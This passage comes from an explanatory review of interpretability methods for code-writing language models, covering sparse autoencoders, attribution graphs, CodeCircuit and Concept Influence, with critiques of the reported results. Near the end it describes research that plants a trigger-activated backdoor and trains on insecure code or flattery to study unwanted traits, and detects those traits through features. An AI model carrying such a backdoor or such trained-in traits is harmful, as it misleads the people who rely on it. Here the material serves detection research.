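Each unit between $A$ and $B$ reads from a few channels and writes to a few others, so an investigator can switch it off separately. The paper reports smaller circuits than competing methods find at the same accuracy, using less than 1% of the training data those methods need. It applies the method to one table of weights in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, and to all the attention and neuron layers of the much smaller GPT-2. The method avoids the enormous amount of computation that sparse training requires, but the paper's main tests also rely on mean ablation, so Drori's concerns may apply to these circuits too.

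*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains dense and sparse models to predict steps in mathematical proofs written in the programming language Lean. It compares five levels of sparsity and repeats the training with different random starting points, which helps to distinguish properties of the task from quirks of a single model.

### From a quotation mark to a design decision

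The string-closing circuit explains how a small model, built to be readable, chooses between two tokens when the syntax allows only one. It doesn't explain why the model opened the string with a double quotation mark, when Python also allows a single one, or what it wrote inside the string. It also doesn't identify the training examples that taught the model the rule.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's (2025) forum post announcing the research, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, pointed out that important decisions presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and suggest that people may need other AI systems to interpret them. They also think some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

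Even apart from size, this method would be hard to apply to a coding agent's decision about whether a program should keep its data in memory or in a database. Pruning needs a task with a measurable right answer, and both options may be reasonable. The string task also has pairs of prompts that differ in a single token, whereas the reasons for using a database could be scattered across the request, the existing files and the results of earlier commands. Most of the sparse models handle only 256 tokens at a time, too few for even a short agent session.

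There is also no single token where the decision can be found. The decision might affect hundreds of lines in several files, and the agent may have written it into a plan before producing any code. A circuit for one of those lines might show only how the model copied the decision from the plan.

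## Features and attribution graphs in ordinary code-writing models

OpenAI trained the model with the string-closing circuit specifically to be readable. The models people use to write code are dense, and their neurons are hard to interpret individually, so researchers often train a separate network to describe a model's activity in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to correspond to one recognisable property of the input or output, such as a loop that is still open.

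### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the list of channel values $x$ for one token at one layer and converts it into a much longer list $a$, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from $a$:

$$a=\sigma(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=aW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $a$ gives that feature's strength. Training adjusts the two tables $W$ and the two lists $b$ to minimise

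$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|a\|_0,$$

where the first term measures the error in rebuilding $x$ and $\|a\|_0$ counts the active features.

Suppose a model has only three channels, with the values (2, 1, 2), and the SAE's dictionary of features includes the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The SAE can break these values down into the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1. To find out what each feature represents, researchers look at texts in which it is strongly active and at the next tokens it makes more likely.

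A second dictionary might contain (2, 1, 2) as a single direction and describe the same activity with one feature. Both descriptions are exact, so the activity alone doesn't show which features the model "really" has. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also warns that an SAE's features aren't guaranteed to be complete.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the model's activity at one point, while a transcoder describes a calculation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that an SAE learns to reproduce the activity it receives, whereas a transcoder learns to imitate what a layer's neurons do with their input. The transcoder does this using a long list of features, few of which are active at once, so each active feature becomes a possible step in the calculation.

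Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* used transcoders to build attribution graphs for an 18-layer model. An attribution graph shows how input tokens and features contributed to a model's next token. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights. The model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph connects the input tokens to features related to Texas, and those features to "Austin".

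The strength of each connection is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect of one unit of that activity on the target $t$. If a Texas feature has an activity of 3 and each unit adds 0.5 to the score of "Austin", the connection has a strength of 1.5. A program then removes the weak connections, because the full graph is too large to read.

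Two simplifications make this arithmetic possible. First, the graph holds fixed which earlier tokens each attention head attends to. When a model closes a string, for example, the graph could show that information from the opening quotation mark affected the closing one, but not why the attention head attended to the opening mark.

The second concerns what the transcoder fails to reproduce. If a layer's neurons produce $m$ and the transcoder produces $\hat{m}$, the graph includes an error node with the value $m-\hat{m}$. With these nodes added, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the agreement is no evidence that the features are correct. A large error node means that an important part of the calculation is unexplained.

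### Looking for a feature of correct code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features that distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. They gave Gemma-2-2B about 1,000 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, each with a description and three tests, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three. The model always chose the most probable next token, and 29.9% of its programs were correct.

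Tahimic and Cheng used existing SAEs to read the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any code. From all 26 layers, they picked the feature whose strength best indicated a wrong program and another that best indicated a correct one. They chose two more features for interventions, based on how much more often each was active before one kind of program than before the other. They used half of the exercises to choose the features, 10% to set thresholds and intervention strengths, and 40% for the tests.

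The feature for wrong programs caught 98.5% of them, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.821. Flagging every program would score about 0.824, because about 70.1% of all the programs were wrong, though Tahimic and Cheng call the feature's result reliable error detection. If the test exercises had the same pass rate as the whole collection, the feature also flagged about 98% of the correct programs.

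The feature for correct programs had an F1 score of only 0.504, lower than the feature for incorrect programs, largely because fewer programs were correct. Labelling every program correct would score about 0.460, and the feature improved on that baseline by more than the feature for incorrect programs improved on labelling every program incorrect. Both features had an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. These results weaken Tahimic and Cheng's interpretation of the low F1 score as evidence that the model represents errors but not correctness.

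The score for detecting wrong programs rose to 0.986 when the researchers made sampling more random. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also be because the model wrote more wrong programs. If 97% of programs were wrong, flagging every program as wrong would score about 0.985.

### Adding and removing the feature

Tahimic and Cheng then tested whether the features affected the code. In steering, an experimenter adds a chosen direction to the model's activity while it writes:

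$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the feature associated with correct programs fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs. In one case, the original code created a table of letters with every count at zero, and the steered code counted the letters properly.

The same change broke 14.66% of the programs that had been correct. At these rates, it would fix about 28 of every 1,000 programs and break about 44, so the model would do worse overall. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when their error detector predicts a mistake, but that would make little difference with a detector that flags nearly everything.

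The feature associated with wrong programs was less informative. At the chosen strength, the model filled its code with repeated 8s, and an unrelated feature at the same strength also ruined the output.

They also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write in the direction of the correct-program feature. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, while the same edit for an unrelated feature broke 19.0%. However, the edited model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. This is good evidence that the model needs the direction to write code, but the direction may have little to do with whether the code is correct.

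Steering towards correct programs increased the model's attention to the tests in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that writing correct code depends on attending more to the tests than to the description. But the tests in their prompts also supplied the function's name and the form of its inputs. Removing the tests, or keeping them and shortening the description, would measure the tests' importance more directly.

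Some of these effects persisted in a version of Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The same steering fixed 2.93% of that model's wrong programs. The error feature scored 0.772, again close to the score for flagging every program as wrong, which was 0.762 because 38.4% of the model's programs passed.

### CodeCircuit

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) looks for signs of errors in the shape of an attribution graph. It uses the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-2B on MBPP exercises in Python and on versions translated into Java and C++. For each line of generated code, a program builds a graph, removes its weaker nodes and summarises the rest. The summary includes the number of active features, the total influence of the error nodes, the density of connections and the probability of the most likely next token. A classifier made of decision trees then learns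 from these summaries to distinguish correct lines from incorrect ones.

The table gives the AUC for each language. The eight baselines are single scores, such as the model's confidence in its next token.

| Language | Share of lines labelled wrong | Best baseline | CodeCircuit | Trained on either of the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18.4% | 0.514 | 0.799 | 0.532, 0.554 |
| Java | 38.3% | 0.575 | 0.681 | 0.587, 0.622 |
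| C++ | 33.2% | 0.591 | 0.722 | 0.571, 0.593 |

CodeCircuit beat every baseline when it was trained and tested on the same language. But a threshold low enough to catch 95% of wrong lines would also flag about four in five correct ones. The classifier also transferred poorly between languages. The paper calls this transfer robust, but compares it only with the model's confidence. For C++, one transferred classifier beat the best baseline by less than 0.003, and the other did worse.

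The way GPT-4o labelled the lines may have made the task easier. Once a line violated the exercise's requirements, GPT-4o labelled every later line as incorrect too, even if nothing was wrong with it. Later lines were therefore more likely to be labelled as incorrect, and their graphs tend to contain more active features because they cover more text. CodeCircuit's classifier receives the number of active features, so it could do better than chance by estimating how far into the program a line is.

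The AUC rose from about 0.80 for programs of 10 lines to nearly 0.92 for 30 lines. The paper attributes this to the richer activity in longer programs, but the labels could produce the same pattern. The paper doesn't report results for a classifier given only the line number, which would help separate these explanations. It also doesn't compare CodeCircuit with a classifier trained on the model's ordinary activity, which would show whether the graphs are worth the extra computation.

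### Changing one line of a binary search

CodeCircuit's published intervention concerns a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. The model wrote `high = mid` where the program needed `high = mid - 1`, so the range could stop shrinking and the program could run forever.

In the graph for that line, He and colleagues found a feature that they interpret as a preference for "greedy matching". When they set the feature to zero and ran the model again, the model wrote `high = mid - 1` and completed the function correctly. This supports the counterfactual claim that, with everything else the same, the model would not have written the faulty line if that feature had been inactive.

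It is much weaker evidence that the feature's name is accurate. The feature might have favoured short expressions, or a familiar form of binary search that uses `high = mid`. Applying the same change to other programs would help decide between these explanations. The paper mentions that strengthening other features also corrected some errors, but doesn't say how many features were tested, how often the changes worked or how much correct code they broke. Given Tahimic and Cheng's results, the last of these matters most.

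### Predicting an error and explaining it

The binary search case is only one example, but it explains more than the AUC of 0.799 does. CodeCircuit's classifier receives counts and other measurements of each graph's shape, but no information about what the features represent, so two lines with similar graphs could contain entirely different mistakes. Even a classifier that predicted errors perfectly would not show why the model chose a wrong line over a correct one.

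Tahimic and Cheng's error feature is further from explaining why code is wrong. They measured it before the model had written anything, so it can't be a response to a particular bug. It may reflect how difficult or unfamiliar the exercise is. It could still be a useful warning if it were accurate, just as the length of an exercise might help predict whether a student will get it wrong.

Steering can also mislead an investigator who wants to explain existing code. Adding a direction shows that it can change the model's output, but the direction may have played no part in the original output, especially if the experimenter adds much more of it than normally occurs. Removing an active feature, as in the binary search, tests more directly whether it contributed.

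### When a small change selects different features

An attribution graph predicts the effect of changing a feature, and rerunning the model with that change can test the prediction. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports such tests on two small general-purpose models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Most of the SAEs in these tests use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero.

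Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. The third feature is therefore inactive. An experimenter then switches off a feature in the previous layer, which lowers the second score to 2.9. The third feature now replaces the second, so its activation rises from 0 to 3.0 while the second's drops to 0. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second feature will fall only to 2.9 and that the third will stay at 0.

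When Li switched off one feature, the set of features selected in the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. Reducing the feature by a tenth still changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. On the main pair, the attribution graph's predictions had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts every score and then selects the top features again. Its median error was 0.121.

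The margin graph predicted features more accurately than the standard graph, but it was worse at predicting the model's behavior. Li put the predicted feature values back into Pythia-70M and measured how they affected its preference between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph, 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When the SAE selects a different feature, its description jumps suddenly, but a change in the part it leaves out cancels much of that jump, so the model itself may have changed very little.

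The result weakens the idea that a list of active features is the same as the model's calculation, but it is unclear how far this applies to the two coding studies. A pair of SAEs that keep every positive score had a median error of only 0.075. The SAEs that Tahimic and Cheng used give each feature its own threshold, so features don't compete for a fixed number of places. A feature can still jump when it crosses its threshold, however. Li defined the margin for this type of SAE but didn't test it, and the experiments didn't cover transcoders or code.

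### Gaps in the features and changes of dictionary

Error nodes cover a substantial part of the activity in some models. The public SAEs in Li's tests left between 6% and 22% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained. This unexplained part can cause disproportionately large errors when a prediction passes through several layers. When Li used the standard graph to predict the effect of a change two layers later, translating it into features at the middle layer and back, the error was 0.884. The error was 0.053 when the prediction stayed in the model's own channels throughout. Translating into features had discarded changes in the unexplained part.

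The choice of dictionary also affects the graph. Li trained SAEs on the same model from different random starting points. Only 20% of the features in one could be represented by a single feature in another, while the rest needed combinations. With combinations, one SAE's graph could reproduce 85% of another's, measured by squared connection strength. That fell to 47% when the first graph kept only its own active features, as published graphs normally do. Most of the loss involved features just below the cutoff.

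Graphs can look much more stable when the dictionary stays the same. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared graphs built at neighbouring layers for the same prompt, measuring overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appeared in either graph. Overlap was low in the early layers but settled at about 0.9 from the intermediate layers on. This suggests that a concept develops fairly consistently within one model, but a second dictionary might still divide that concept up differently.

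### Graphs as hypotheses

People who use attribution graphs often agree that the graphs need testing. Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing as "a tool for hypothesis generation". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, likewise uses graphs to suggest mechanisms, then tests them by changing the model's activity. On this view, a graph that leaves out a great deal can still be useful if it leads to a worthwhile experiment.

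Patel and colleagues followed this approach with 100 questions like the one about Dallas. They had GPT-5 mini group the features in each graph by meaning. In 97 graphs, it found a group for the unstated middle step, such as Texas. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely. The tests therefore support both the groups and their role in the answer, though researchers already understood the mechanism for this task fairly well.

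A good hypothesis must also be falsifiable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study of whether models plan rhymes. The study required that the features predict the rhyming word before the model wrote it, and that changing them affect that word. A claim about code could be tested in a similar way. If a feature represents a plan to use a loop, it should be active before the loop begins, and suppressing it should make the model write something else.

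This defence applies better to the binary search than to CodeCircuit's main results, because those results are classifier scores, which are predictions without a proposed mechanism. The defence also doesn't guarantee that a graph will suggest the right hypothesis. Anthropic's researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say the examples they published are successes, whereas an investigator has to explain a particular faulty line, whether or not its graph is informative.

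Interpreting a graph by hand can take one to two hours. Patel and colleagues automated the work for 3 to 61 cents of computing per graph, depending on its size, but their method grouped nodes too coarsely to show how the model did arithmetic. They also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, had a model select the ten most promising and found two of those interesting. This is a sensible way to look for new mechanisms, but it is slow if the aim is to explain a given piece of code.

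### The largest models and longest outputs

The largest open model with published graphs appears to be Qwen3 32B. *ADAG* (2026) traced its answers to questions about capital cities using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku may be larger, but its size isn't public. Both coding studies used a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and only one of them, CodeCircuit, built attribution graphs.

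Length is the greater obstacle for code. One graph explains the scores for a single next token, so CodeCircuit's graph for a line represents one point in the model's writing rather than every choice in that line. Its longest programs had 30 lines. CodeCircuit also skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. If that limit included the code written so far, a 30-line program could average at most about 18 characters a line.

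*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) handles longer reasoning by tracing selected tokens and combining the results into a small graph for each sentence. Something similar might work for code, but an investigator would first have to know which tokens matter. Tracing every token in a 20,000-token agent session would take 20,000 graphs. At Patel and colleagues' prices, labelling them would cost roughly $600 to $12,000, even if graphs for a large coding model were no bigger than those for Gemma-2-2B.

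### From a feature to training examples

An investigator who has found an important feature can also ask which training examples strengthened it. *Concept Influence*, from February 2026, does this by changing the target of an influence function. In place of a particular output, it uses the activity $f_v(x)$ of a direction $v$ when the model processes a text $x$:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

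The formula omits the usual minus sign, as the paper does. It connects two kinds of attribution, because $v$ is a model component and $z$ is a training example.

The change is meant to prevent matches on incidental wording. In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The researchers grouped the training examples using features from another model's SAE. Ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence, aimed at a direction for "evil" answers, gave high scores to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

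In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, in which half of the examples were harmless and half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, extreme opinions or faulty arithmetic. They ranked the examples, retrained the models without the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and had a language model score the answers for "evil" or flattery from 0 to 100. They used known directions for these two traits as $v$, instead of SAE features.

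Across the datasets and traits, removing the training examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the unwanted trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. The two rankings correlated only moderately, at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets. A simpler method reduced flattery more than Concept Influence did in Qwen after training on opinions or medical advice.

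The insecure-code tests are less informative. Qwen's score for "evil" was only about 1 after training on the full mixture, so removing examples could hardly lower it. Training on only the highest-ranked examples gave a clearer result, raising the score about tenfold. Llama showed no such effect from insecure code, so there was nothing to trace. The researchers didn't measure whether either model wrote more or less secure code after the examples were removed. Their results concern how insecure code affected other answers and don't identify the source of a particular vulnerability.

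Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, almost the same as ordinary influence functions, while a shortcut called Vector Filter took 57 seconds. The shortcut measures only how active the chosen direction is when the model processes each example, and doesn't estimate what training on that example would do. Vector Filter worked well when the training examples resembled the unwanted answers and sometimes failed completely on the faulty arithmetic.

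Vector Filter did best on a real collection of conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on the full collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training it on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but the "evil" score rose only to 0.8.

One small test did start from learned features. Researchers planted a backdoor in a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, so that a trigger made it produce hostile text. They compared feature dictionaries from before and after the backdoor training to find new features, without using knowledge of the trigger, and then ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. In the best version, the ranking had an average precision of about 0.95. Half of the examples contained the backdoor, so this search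 was much easier than finding CodeTracer's 20 poisoned files among 80,000. For ordinary coding mistakes, a comparable test would require finding a feature that causes the mistake, then retraining the model without the examples that strengthened that feature.
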